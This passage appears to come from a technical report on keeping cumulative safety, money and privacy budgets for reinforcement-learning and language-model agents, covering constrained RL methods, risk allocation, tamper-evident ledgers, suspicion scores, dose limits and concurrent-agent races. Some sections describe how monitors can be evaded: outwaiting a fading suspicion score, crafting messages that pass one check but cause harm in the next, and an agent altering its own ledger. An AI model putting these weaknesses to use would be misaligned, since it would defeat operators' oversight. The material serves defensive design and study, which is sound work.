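| Expected cumulative | Average total cost at most *d* | Average total of *Nd* | Only if *d* = 0 |
| Joint chance | Chance of ever reaching an unsafe state at most *d* | Chance of up to *Nd* | Only if *d* = 0 |
| Almost-sure cumulative | Total cost at most *d*, almost surely | Total of *Nd* | Only if *d* = 0 |
| Expected instantaneous | Average cost at each step at most *d* | The same average at each step | Yes, but the total is unlimited |
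| Almost-sure instantaneous | Cost of each step at most *d*, almost surely | The same cap on each step | Yes, but the total is unlimited |

No row with a positive *d* caps the total over an unlimited number of episodes. The almost-sure cumulative constraint comes closest, because it rules out the rare episode with a cost of 100. It would only have to cover a longer period to become a true budget.

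Wachi and colleagues also prove that the almost-sure cumulative constraint is equivalent to a limit on each step. When costs cannot be negative, the total stays within *d* exactly when each step's cost is no more than what remains of *d*. A filter applies the same test. Whether the per-step limit keeps the total within *d* across repeated episodes therefore depends on whether the remainder carries over or resets to *d* when a new episode begins.

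The step-by-step version also lets an agent learn from being stopped. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that estimates the cost of each action, adds a margin for error and chooses only among actions that fit within the current limit. If no action fits, the agent makes an emergency stop and starts again from a safe state. The algorithm then penalises the action that led to the stop, more heavily when the cost estimates are more certain, so the agent learns over time to avoid states where no action fits. But if every emergency stop also restores the full budget, an agent that stops often could incur a total cost far above *d* in a day.

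### Why the agent must know what remains

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, imagine a robot that has to cross a hazardous area, where each moment counts against a safety budget. Two paths lead to the goal, and both stay within the budget. The paths cross in the middle, and a robot that starts on one and switches to the other may exceed the budget. At the crossing, the robot can't choose the right path from its position alone, because the choice depends on how much of the budget it has already used.

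Castellano and colleagues use their game to prove that this is a general problem. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat every turn alike. If it ever goes left, it might go left six times, so the only safe policy of this kind always goes right and scores nothing. They then prove that a policy that depends on the state and just one extra number, the remaining budget, can do as well as any policy that remembers the whole history.

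They also define the *minimal budget* of an action, which is the smallest remaining budget that lets the agent take the action and still finish safely. It equals the damage the action might do, plus the budget the agent may still need from the worst state that could follow, even if it acts as carefully as possible from then on. An agent that takes only actions whose minimal budget is within its remaining budget will never exceed the limit. Unlike a simple filter, this test accounts for what may happen after the action. Suppose a job has two steps that each do 2 units of damage, and the agent has 3 units of budget left. A filter would allow the first step and block the second, leaving the job half done. If abandoning the job causes further damage, the minimal budget of the first step takes that into account before the agent starts.

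*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that learn from recorded data. Its method calculates in advance whether each possible remaining allowance is enough for the agent to finish safely, then rules out actions that would leave too little.

The minimal budget is less useful for rare failures because it counts possible damage as if it were certain. An action with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful deletion needs as much budget as one that always deletes the wrong account. Someone also has to discover that the failure is possible. For a problem with 100 states and 10 actions, Castellano and colleagues' formula calls for about 1.7 million trials of each action in each state to find all such possibilities with 99% confidence. Deducting the estimated probability of these failures from a risk budget is more practical.

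### Adding the budget to the state

*State augmentation* gives the agent the missing number. The version in Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, set the remainder *z* to the budget *d*.
2. After each action, subtract its cost from *z*. (If the limit discounts later costs, also divide the result by the discount factor, so that *z* stays in the money of the current step.)
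3. Show the agent *z* along with the ordinary state, so that its policy can choose different actions in the same situation when different amounts remain.
4. Leave the agent's reward unchanged while *z* is at least zero. Once *z* is negative, replace it with a large fixed penalty at every step.
5. Train the agent with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Step 4 removes the need for a separate constraint because it penalizes the agent for exceeding the budget. In theory the penalty should be infinite. If some policy can then keep the expected penalty finite, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. Training needs a finite penalty, but as that penalty grows, the best achievable result provably approaches the best result under an infinite one.

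In practice, the agent receives *z* as a fraction of the budget. With a $200 refund budget, the fraction starts at 1 and drops to 0.75 after a $50 refund. The agent might offer the next customer a refund at 0.75 but suggest a repair at 0.1.

### What the experiments found

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The budgets ranged from 10 to 80 units of cost. They trained with five random seeds and evaluated the policies on 100 trajectories, with fewer for one algorithm.

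On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, with a budget of 30, the modified versions of all three standard algorithms stayed within the limit in every test. The Lagrangian versions did not, nor did *constrained policy optimization*, a well-known method for limiting the average. With a double pendulum and a budget of 40, the methods that limited the average learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but individual episodes varied widely. On the robot navigation tasks, with a budget of 20, the new method exceeded the limit in a few episodes, while the average-based methods exceeded it regularly. The new method also did worse at the task on average, mainly because of a few episodes in which it favoured safety.

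These results are encouraging, but "with probability one" applies to the ideal policy, not the trained one. If a trained agent passed 500 independent tests without a violation, its violation rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 60 sessions a day at the retailer's scale. A trained agent therefore still needs a filter outside it.

Another experiment removed parts of the method to test their effects. Without the penalty, the double-pendulum agent behaved much like one with no safety training. With the penalty but without the remainder, it stayed far below the budget and did the task badly, presumably because it could not tell how much of the budget was left. On the simpler pendulum task, hiding the remainder made little difference. Those episodes all started from nearly the same position, so the amount spent by any given moment varied little between them. Testing only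 on such similar episodes can therefore make the remainder look unnecessary.

Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but they became more common again at penalties of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attributed this increase to numerical problems in training.

### Carrying the remainder into the next episode

*Sauté RL* resets *z* to *d* at the start of every episode, so the total safety cost of *N* episodes can reach *Nd*. If each episode instead started with whatever the last one left, and the agent never exceeded that remainder, the total for the whole series would be at most *d*, by the same subtraction as before. The agent's training would have to change in three ways.

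**The agent must be able to work with any remainder, including zero.** In the experiments, policies trained with a budget of 60 worked about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that they exceeded the limit in some episodes. Policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept within the limit more reliably. But a remainder that carries over will eventually fall below 5, and these agents were never trained to start an episode with so little. The retailer's agent must also have something useful to do that uses none of the budget, such as passing the customer to a human.

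**The agent must have a reason to save.** If training rewards the agent only for the current episode, it has no reason to leave any of the budget for later ones. With a budget of 60 for three episodes, it may spend all 60 in the first. The designer can avoid this by treating the whole day as one episode made up of customer sessions, so that wasting money in the morning reduces the agent's reward in the afternoon.

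**The agent needs to track how much work is still to come as well as how much of the budget is left.** A remaining budget of $2,000 is plenty at 11 p.m. but very little at noon. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both quantities, along with information about the situation, to set a limit for the next action. It starts from the premise that a policy can meet a budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions.

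Yu and colleagues' algorithm for tasks that never end keeps a running total of violations. It divides *T* steps into about √*T* blocks for planning, but the total carries over from one block to the next. Increases in the total reduce the agent's reward, and the penalty for a further violation rises with the total, up to a maximum. The rule for calculating the reward stays the same, whereas the Lagrangian method keeps changing its penalty and so changes the problem the agent is trying to solve.

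Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation after *T* steps is at most about √*T*, multiplied by factors that depend on the problem. The average violation per step therefore becomes small over a long run, even though the total may keep growing. After a million steps, for example, √*T* is only 1,000. In simulations of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, their algorithm's total violation grew more slowly than the number of steps, while that of two earlier algorithms grew in proportion to it.

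The total in this method can go below zero, so an agent that stays under its allowance builds up credit for later violations. This suits a limit on long-run average spending, but it would be wrong for a limit on injuries, because a year without an accident does not make it acceptable to cause one later.

### Learning bounds that forbid offsetting

An agent that doesn't yet know how much each action adds to the total will sometimes exceed its limit while it learns. Theorists study how fast the total overrun grows over *T* training episodes. If it grows more slowly than *T*, the average overrun per episode approaches zero.

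*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes two measures of constraint violation. The *weak* violation adds up the differences between cost and limit across all episodes, so episodes below the limit cancel those above it. The *strong* violation adds up only the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit. A bound on the strong violation also bounds the weak one, but not the other way round.

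All known bounds for primal-dual methods were weak until Müller and colleagues proved a strong one. Their bound on overruns grows roughly like *T*^0.93, where *T* is the number of episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves this to about √*T*. Ignoring constants, that reduces the bound after a million episodes from about 380,000 to 1,000.

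Neither bound gives the operator a fixed budget for the whole of training, because √*T* still grows without end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses both loosening the limit slightly during learning, which accepts small violations, and tightening it, which leaves a margin for errors in what the agent has learned. An operator could tighten the limit with any of these methods, for example by training with a limit of $18,000 in refunds when the real budget is $20,000.

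### Dividing a mission's risk among its steps

Splitting a limit on a whole plan's risk into shares for its parts, as described earlier, is called *risk allocation*. Ono and Williams developed it in 2008, according to *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*.

Equal shares are simple but often wasteful. Suppose a robot may take a total risk of 1% over a route with ten stretches. Nine cross open ground, each with a risk of 0.001%, and the tenth goes through a narrow passage with a risk of 0.9%. The whole trip has a risk of at most 0.909%, but equal shares of 0.1% would forbid the passage. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with shares that the planner adjusts repeatedly, using a simulated vehicle. With equal shares, the true risk was much lower than the risk allowed, so the plan was more cautious than necessary.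 With adjusted shares, the true risk was close to the risk allowed.

A planner can also start with equal shares of the allowed risk and pass on what a stretch doesn't need, as *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) does. If a stretch has a share of 1 in 1,000 but the chosen path carries a risk of only 1 in 4,000, the remaining 3 in 4,000 goes to later stretches. The planner knows this amount before the robot moves and passes on only risk that it never took, so it avoids the mistake of taking a risk and then not counting it because nothing went wrong.

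The mission's length also has to be part of the limit. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) bounds the chance of a violation within *T* steps by

*ρ*₀ + *δT*,

where *ρ*₀ is a fixed amount and *δ* is the extra risk allowed per step. With *δ* = 0, the formula gives one budget for a whole task, but a new task brings a new budget. With *ρ*₀ = 0, it gives a rate, such as 1% per million steps. After 100 million steps, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits anything. An operator who wants a lifetime limit has to set *δ* to zero and count the agent's whole working life as one task.

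### Keeping the limit during training

Any harm an agent does while training outside a simulator is real, so it should count toward the total too. Wachi, Shen and Sui's survey includes methods that limit expected cumulative cost and learn by acting. Only one of these guarantees safety during training. Most have no safety guarantee, and the rest guarantee safety only once training has converged. Learning from existing records avoids this problem because the agent doesn't act while it learns.

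*Sauté RL* does not prevent violations during training either. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with smaller budgets had smaller bursts of cost early in training, so they start with a very small budget and gradually raise it towards the real one. The algorithm raises the current budget if costs are well below it and lowers the budget if they are well above it. Their experiments suggest that the gradual increase improves safety. It does not guarantee safety, though, and it works only if the agent can do the task on the smallest budget.

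*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that generates many models of how the world might respond to the agent's actions. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays below the limit, with a margin, in every model. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the truth, so the policy is probably safe in reality. As the agent collects data, the algorithm narrows the range of models and can accept more rewarding policies.

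Under the method's assumptions, there is a high probability, which the operator can choose, that the expected cost stays within *d* in every training episode. The method kept the limit in two simulated balancing tasks, whereas a version that relied on the average model broke it in both. A remote-controlled race car trained with the method also improved at driving around a stack of tyres without exceeding its limit on collisions. The method needs prior knowledge that makes at least one policy safe from the beginning, so the car did not learn from scratch. The guarantee limits only the expected cost per episode, so *N* training episodes can have a total expected cost of *Nd*.

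Averages can hide how harm happens during training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs. One stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row, the other for at most three at a time. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps as a share of the episode. They also tested five algorithms on a simple task in which the agent moves around a circular forbidden zone. On the two hardest of its four levels, none learned to reach the best permitted area while keeping within the cost limit.

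### Language-model agents

At most a few dozen measurements describe each pendulum or robot in these experiments, and the quantity being limited is easy to calculate. A language-model agent's state includes everything in the conversation, and someone has to judge whether a disclosure or a deletion was harmful. Yu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a table of every state, so it could not handle such an agent without changes. State augmentation would be easier to adapt, because a developer could add the remaining budget to the text the model reads and train the model on many different values.

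Researchers have already applied constrained training to language models. Wachi, Shen and Sui give the example of Safe RLHF (2023), which uses human feedback to make a model's answers helpful while limiting harmful content. But limiting harm in answers is a different task from keeping a running total over many sessions.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies risk allocation to language-model agents without training them to follow it. It divides a total risk *α* among *K* steps. If each step *k* fails with probability at most *α*ₖ, given that the earlier steps succeeded, then all the steps succeed with probability at least

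(1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*ₖ).

Dividing the risk equally among the steps makes this guarantee as strong as possible, though the gain is tiny. With two steps and a total risk of 10%, equal shares guarantee success 90.25% of the time, and shares of 8% and 2% guarantee 90.16%. Equal shares also worked best of the three divisions tested on a two-stage agent. The paper acknowledges that an unequal division could do better when one step is much harder than the other. It also leaves for later work checking that each step's bound holds after the earlier steps have succeeded. An attacker could make the second step's bound fail by preparing a message that passes the first step and causes trouble in the second.

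## Keeping the account when calls have no memory

An agent can plan around its remaining budget only if it receives that number, and a call with no memory starts without it. So something that outlasts the call has to track the budget. This could be notes the agent writes for itself, the software that runs the agent, the service that carries out its actions, or the company that supplies the model.

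### Four places for the ledger

The simplest ledger is a file that the agent reads at the start of each session and updates at the end. It helps the agent plan, but it can't enforce anything. The agent may record the wrong number, by mistake or because a customer's message misled it. If the file disappears, the next session starts from zero and nobody notices.

The software that runs the agent relays every tool call, so it can record a charge and refuse the call before it runs. The gatekeeper that Yu and colleagues built for PlanTwin works this way. But this software has no record of refunds that staff make by hand. The operator can also edit the ledger, and so can an agent that runs code on the same machine with enough permissions.

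The service the agent acts on, such as the payment system, receives every refund request, whoever sends it, so it is usually the best place for a cap on money. It is less suitable for limiting disclosures. A customer database can log that the agent read an address, but not whether the agent then gave it to the caller. The database could count every read as a disclosure, which is safe, but then information that never left the company would also count toward the limit.

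The model provider processes the text of every call and could add up requests over all of an operator's accounts. However, the operator's software carries out the tool calls, so the provider may see that the agent requested a refund but not whether the customer got it. An operator can also divide its work among several providers. The provider's ledger is still useful because the operator cannot reset it, so the provider can use it to restrain an operator who wants to break the limit.

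| Place | Who can alter the ledger | What it can record | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes | The agent, and anyone who can mislead it | Whatever the agent writes down | The total returns to zero unnoticed |
| Software that runs the agent | The operator, and an agent with enough permissions | Every tool call that passes through | The agent must stop until the operator restores a copy |
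| Service acted upon | The service's owner | Every action on that service | The owner can often rebuild it from other records |
| Model provider | The provider | The text of every call to its models | The operator cannot rebuild it |

The retailer should keep the binding ledger at the last point that every relevant action has to pass, and copy the remaining budget into the agent's instructions at the start of each session. If that copy is wrong, the agent will plan badly, but the limit will still hold.

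### Protecting the balance

In 2016 Apple began to collect statistics from its customers' devices under differential privacy, and each device kept a balance of unused privacy budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the Mac software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. The files that set the privacy parameters were hard to change, and the program overrode any parameter above a fixed maximum. But anyone with administrator rights could edit the database that held the balance. Twice in six months the balance jumped to a number equal to its own age in days, and Tang and colleagues never found out why.

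*Safety Does Not Compose* describes a ledger that is much harder to alter unnoticed. Wu and colleagues give each entry a code calculated from the entry, its position, the previous code and a secret key that the agent doesn't have. Anyone who changes, inserts or reorders entries without the key breaks the chain of codes. The system also signs a checkpoint of the log's length and current totals every round, so nobody can cut off the end undetected, except for entries written since the last checkpoint. If the system restores an older copy of the log, it keeps the newer totals so that a crash doesn't give the agent back budget it has already used.

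It also matters whether the software records a charge before or after it sends the refund. If it records the charge and crashes before sending the refund, the ledger is $50 too high and the retailer loses a little of its budget. If it sends the refund first and then crashes, the ledger omits $50 that has already gone out. When the software can't read the ledger at all, it has to treat the budget as used up.

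### Records that reset

Safeguards against attack also keep records, such as a count of recent violations or a score for how suspicious events have been. Wu and colleagues say a safeguard has *per-trajectory reset* if it starts every run from the same fixed state, whatever happened in earlier runs.

Saving everything the monitor received doesn't always solve this. In the case described earlier, a harmful series and a harmless one give the monitor statistically identical inputs. Its alarms depend only on those inputs and any randomness of its own, so even with a full record, it is equally likely to raise an alarm in both.

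The ledger therefore has to hold facts that the runs don't contain. For the retailer, these might include the time a manager approved a request, or that the agent refused the same request in another session yesterday. Wu and colleagues prove that detection can be perfect if some check on such outside evidence always raises an alarm in the harmful series and never in the harmless one. To prevent the harm, the check must also come before the action.

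### Scores that fade

Many designers would carry a suspicion score from run to run but let it fade, so that one odd event doesn't count against the agent forever. In each round, the system multiplies the old score by a factor *γ* below 1, then keeps the larger of that result and the score for any new evidence. It blocks sensitive actions while the score is at or above a threshold *θ*.

Take *γ* = 0.7, *θ* = 0.5 and a piece of evidence that scores 0.8. After one quiet round the score is 0.56, and the block stays in place. After two it is 0.392, and the system allows sensitive actions again. In general, evidence of size *ρ* stops counting after

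⌊ln(*ρ*/*θ*) / ln(1/*γ*)⌋ + 1

quiet rounds, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The length of the series does not appear in the formula, so the wait is two rounds whether the agent runs ten times or a million. Weaker evidence gains nothing from being carried over. Anything from 0.5 up to about 0.71 drops below the threshold after a single quiet round, just as it would with a reset.

Even with slower fading, evidence soon stops counting when an agent is busy. If the retailer treats each session as a round and sets *γ* to 0.99, the evidence stops counting after 47 sessions, which the retailer gets through in under seven minutes. With *γ* = 0.9999, it takes 4,700 sessions, or about 11 hours.

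Wu and colleagues instead stop the fading permanently once the agent's work has broken an explicit rule, for example when someone has altered the log. Other evidence still fades. They exclude from the score how much an action matters and how unsure the checking model is. A properly approved deletion is a serious action but not a sign of an attack, and if it raised the score, ordinary work would gradually shut the agent down.

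They compared the three rules on identical series of ten rounds, keeping the rest of the system the same. Each series contained one piece of evidence that scored 0.8, then some quiet rounds, then a sensitive action that the system should have blocked. The table gives the share of 200 series in which the action went through.

| Quiet rounds | Score resets | Score fades | Score is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
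| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

In harmless versions of the same series, the agent completed the corresponding task 95.5% to 97.5% of the time under all three rules. The numbers match the formula exactly, as expected, because Wu and colleagues designed the test to isolate this one mechanism. The test does not estimate how often such a system would fail in ordinary use.

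### What a permanent count guarantees

The full system also counts irreversible actions that its own rules mark as unauthorised, and stops once the count reaches a budget *B*. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions in a series, however long, is at most

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*.

Here *m* is the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round. Some unauthorised actions will pass the rules, and *δ* is the smallest chance that a separate checker detects a round containing one of them.

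The first part, *B* + *m* − 1, covers actions that the rules catch. At the last check before the system stops, the count is at most *B* − 1, and the agent can take at most *m* more actions before the next check. The second part covers actions that the rules miss. Each round with such an action has a chance of at least *δ* of ending the series, so on average there are at most 1/*δ* such rounds, with up to *m* actions in each.

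With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the bound is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8. If the checker detects only one such round in ten (*δ* = 0.1), the bound rises to 24. Both bounds hold whether there are a hundred rounds or a million.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and no round contains more than *m* of them.
- The checker's chance of noticing never falls below *δ*, whatever happened earlier.
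- Nothing lowers the count during the series, including a restart.

The second assumption is the weakest because it depends on how well a model performs against people trying to mislead it. In a stress test with 18 kinds of attack, the system stopped at least 51% of attempts of each kind. When the checker was the same model as the agent, the lowest rate for any kind was 39%. Wu and colleagues caution that these rates are not estimates of *δ*, since they include attempts that the rules caught. The first part of the bound doesn't need a checker, so it holds even if the attacker controls the checker.

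Eight wrongful deletions would be far too many for a retailer that wants at most a 1% chance of one. The stopping rule described earlier can meet that target, but only with a valid estimate of each risk. Wu and colleagues' count needs no such estimate, but it takes effect only after a violation. The retailer could use both, but the bound covers only one series. If staff reset the count to zero after every stop, each restart allows another eight wrongful deletions.

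### The cost of never forgetting

A permanent score gives anyone who can trigger it a way to stop the agent's work. Wu and colleagues tested this with an attacker whose only goal was to stop the work. None of the attacked series completed all its work, although every ordinary harmless series did. The system also recorded none of the forced stops that alert an operator.

They conclude that the record should stand until someone with authority clears it, however much time passes. Their system's rules for work it has already refused would also suit clearing a suspicion score. Under those rules, a new approval counts only if it was issued after the refusal, and one signed record must cover both the action and its destination, so nobody can assemble a permission from parts of others. To clear a score, the reviewer would sign a statement that names the evidence, explains it and lists what the agent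 may do again. The ledger would keep the old entry and add the clearance below it, so that a later reviewer could check the decision.

The retailer can limit the disruption by attaching each score to one customer or one task instead of the whole deployment. If one session in 1,000 raises a permanent score, staff have ten to review each day. Wu and colleagues warn that without staff to review these sessions, a safety mechanism causes an outage.

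Review can clear a suspicion, but it can't undo a harm that has already happened. In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) note that a user's renewed consent does not reset past privacy loss. Suppose a caller pretends to be a customer and gets three fields of her record. Staff can clear the customer of suspicion the next day, but the disclosure ledger must still count those fields as disclosed because the caller still has them.

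### Budgets that renew

Many budgets start again after a fixed time, which caps the total for each period but not for several periods together. Apple's system is the best-documented example. Each record that a Mac sent had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2. Across the four kinds of data that Apple first announced, which included emojis and newly typed words, Tang and colleagues found that the rules allowed a total loss of 16 a day. The allowance renewed every day, so after a year the permitted total was 5,840. Even a loss of 16 lets one person's data change a probability by a factor of nearly 9 million. (One of the four kinds was not yet in use on Macs, so the real maximum there was 6 a day.)

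Unused allowance also carried over, so a person could send more than the daily figure in a single day. The normal allowance for emojis was one record a day, but someone who used no emojis for 20 days and then typed them in ten languages could send ten records on one day and ten on the next.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, objected that this defeats much of the purpose of having a budget. Apple said it kept user data for up to three months, so weeks of one person's records could enter the same analysis. The reports carried no user or device identifiers, but Tang and colleagues left open how much protection that adds. The sums above assume the worst case, in which someone can link all of a person's records.

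The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends limiting a worker's radiation dose over two periods at once. The dose should average at most 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose to the body) a year over five years and never exceed 50 in one year, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. A worker who receives 50 in one year may therefore receive only 50 more over the other four. The United States has the yearly limit of 50 but not the five-year average, according to ORSIF's *International Framework Comparison*, so a worker there may receive 250 in five years instead of 100.

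Regulators count doses over years because they assume that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, with no safe threshold, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) explains. On that assumption, the total dose matters more than its timing. Applied strictly, the assumption would call for a lifetime limit, since 20 a year still adds up to 800 over a 40-year career.

US rules do prevent a reset when a worker changes jobs. *10 C.F.R. Subpart C* requires an employer to reduce a worker's radiation allowance for the year by any dose received while working for someone else. A retailer that replaces its agent with a new version, or with another company's product, should likewise carry the ledger over.

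A limit also gives people no reason to stay well below it, so US rules have long required employers to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing that principle while keeping the limits (NRC, 2026).

### Choosing the period

A charge should stay in the total for as long as the harm it stands for lasts. That gives different periods for the different things the retailer counts:

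| What the ledger records | How long it matters | When the charge can leave the total |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Until the company has absorbed the loss | After a day for the daily budget and a year for the yearly one |
| Disclosure of an address | Until the customer moves | When the address changes |
| Disclosure of a date of birth | For life | Never |
| Risk of a permanent deletion | For as long as the customer needs the account | Never, while the agent is in service |
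| Suspicion about a request | Until someone explains the evidence | After an authorised review |

Letting an entry in the account fade is appropriate when the harm itself fades. A leaked delivery time is less useful to a thief each hour and useless once the parcel is indoors, so its entry could shrink at the same rate. But the passage of time does not explain suspicious evidence, and if a suspicion score fades, anyone can lower it by waiting.

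A short and a long budget can apply together, like the nested totals for customers and the whole deployment. If the retailer added a yearly budget of $3 million to its daily budget of $20,000, bad days could still use the full daily amount, but on no more than 150 days a year.

A budget that resets at a fixed time can also allow twice its limit in a short span. If a $20,000 daily budget renews at midnight, the agent can refund $20,000 just before and $20,000 just after. The five-year radiation limit has the same gap if the periods are fixed blocks. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. A *rolling* budget closes the gap by counting the last 24 hours, or the last five years, at every moment, so the ledger has to store the time of each charge. Unused allowance should expire, or at least be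 capped, so that the agent cannot build it up over quiet weeks and use it all in one day.

### Budgets for what an agent remembers

Many assistants do remember their users between sessions, and they need a ledger for a different reason, which is that they can leak private information a little at a time. Suppose a meal-planning app asks your assistant for dinner ideas every day. The assistant never mentions your diabetes, but it always suggests meals low in sugar, and after a few weeks the app's owner can guess that you have it. In June 2026, *Agents That Know Too Much* described accounting for such losses over a whole session, instead of query by query, as an open problem.

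*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for one kind of assistant. The language model that writes the answers never receives the user's memories. Instead, a trusted program reads them and picks one instruction from a fixed public list, such as "give advice that suits someone watching their blood sugar". The choice is partly random, so it is only weak evidence about the user. The program keeps a ledger for each sensitive trait. If a memory bears on both diabetes and debt, reading it adds to both ledgers. If a read would take any ledger over its budget, the program gives the model a generic instruction instead.

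Kim and colleagues prove that the whole conversation then satisfies differential privacy with the chosen budget for each trait, even if the app chooses each question based on earlier answers. With a budget of 2, the conversation can change the app's estimate of the odds that you have diabetes by a factor of at most 7.4. The proof assumes that someone has listed every memory that could reveal the trait. It also assumes that the program selects which memories to read without looking at their contents, which rules out the usual search for relevant memories.

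They tested the method on pairs of invented users who differed in one trait, with conversations of 16 questions. They then used a classifier to distinguish the two users based on the model's answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.84 when the model received the raw memories and 0.49 with the new method. The new method's answers used the relevant trait almost as well, scoring 0.51 against 0.52 for raw memories on a scale from 0 to 1. Purely generic advice scored 0.43. These figures are for a small, 7-billion-parameter model, and two others of similar size gave broadly similar results on privacy.

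The experiment also shows how a ledger can fail. Each read used two-thirds of a unit, so the budget of 2 covered three reads. When Kim and colleagues removed the cap, the total reached 5.33 by the end of the conversation. When they counted each read against only one of the traits that the memory related to, the ledger for the other trait stayed at 2.0 while the true total was 4.0. Both changes made the answers more personal, so an operator who looked only at customer satisfaction might mistake them for improvements.

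Lin and colleagues extend the calculation to assistants that also rewrite their own instructions from experience. They propose setting a limit, before the assistant starts, on how many times it may consult private data. Every attempt counts toward the limit, including retries and attempts that produce nothing usable, because the assistant consults the data each time. Once it reaches the limit, the assistant falls back on a public default.

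Lin and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose user cannot make evening appointments. The assistant drafts four new sets of instructions, making up to eight attempts at each. Each attempt has a privacy loss of 0.025, for a total of 32 × 0.025 = 0.80. Choosing the best draft adds 0.30, and two reads of the assistant's memory while booking add 0.25 each. This brings the total privacy loss to 1.60, with a failure probability *δ* below one in a million. Lin and colleagues calculated these figures but have not built the assistant.

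The total is valid only if the booking depends on no private information except those protected results. If the assistant reads the raw memory and requests an evening slot whenever the user is free, the clinic can learn about the restriction from a single request, regardless of the total recorded in the ledger. In the example, the assistant therefore chooses between two daytime slots for everyone, so users who would have preferred the evening do not get it.

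## Sharing one budget among agents that act at the same time

If two agents each find $10 left of a $100 budget and both spend it, the total reaches $110. Programmers call this a *race*, because the result depends on the order in which the agents' steps happen. The stopping rule described earlier prevents it only if no other agent can use the ledger between the check and the charge.

Khan reproduced the fault with live agents. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made one model call that used 23. Each agent checked before its call that the budget could cover an estimated 31 units, then added the actual amount to the total afterward. All three checked before any had finished, so they all went ahead and together used 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials. Khan had set the model to respond almost identically every time, so the trials show how the fault works but not how common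 it is.

### Three ways to prevent a race

**Fixed shares** give each agent its own part of the budget and no access to the rest. When Khan split the 60 units into three shares of 20, no agent could cover the estimate of 31, so none of them ran. With a budget of 100, each share was 33, and all three agents finished, using 69 units in total. Agents with fixed shares don't have to communicate, but one agent cannot use what another leaves unused.

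**A ledger that handles one action at a time** stays locked from when an agent checks the balance until that agent has acted and recorded how much of the budget it used. This wastes none of the budget, but all other agents have to wait. If the retailer locked its ledger for each ten-minute session, it could serve only 144 customers a day.

A **reservation** locks the ledger only long enough to set aside the most an action could use. The agent then acts, and the ledger confirms the amount actually used or cancels the reservation if nothing happened. In Khan's test with 60 units, one agent reserved 31, which left too little for the other two. *Agent libOS* distinguishes this from a simple check, which can reject an action that exceeds the remaining budget but doesn't set anything aside for an action it allows. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), the ledger sets aside $3,800 for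 an invoice before the agent receives a single-use permission for that exact payment.

| Remedy | What makes it safe | Wasted budget | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | No agent can spend another's share | Whatever an agent leaves unused | None while the share lasts |
| One action at a time | Every agent has to use the ledger | None | Each agent waits for those ahead of it |
| Reservations | Each reservation covers the highest possible cost | The unused part of each reservation, until the action ends | One short exchange with the ledger |

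Reservations suit the retailer best. With 70 sessions in progress and $50 reserved for each, they would tie up $3,500 of the $20,000 daily budget. They would tie up less if the agent reserved money only when it was about to pay. More accurate estimates also tie up less money but can take time. In Khan's tests of spending on model calls, the default estimate was on average 6.2 times the true cost. Counting the text exactly before each call brought the ratio close to 1 and added roughly one to two seconds per call.

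Fixed shares are better when agents lose contact with the ledger. If $50 is left when the connection between two warehouses fails, neither can tell whether the other has spent it. If the rules let both spend it, they may spend $100, and if the rules let neither spend it, the $50 goes unused. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that agents can safely keep spending while cut off only if someone has already assigned each part of the budget to one of them.

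*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a counter whose shares can move after they are assigned. If a shop has 40 items and must keep at least 10, it can sell 30, so each of three data centres gets the right to sell 10. A centre that runs short can receive some of another's rights. Most sales then need no contact between centres, which could add hundreds of milliseconds to each sale.

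### Payments that may or may not have gone through

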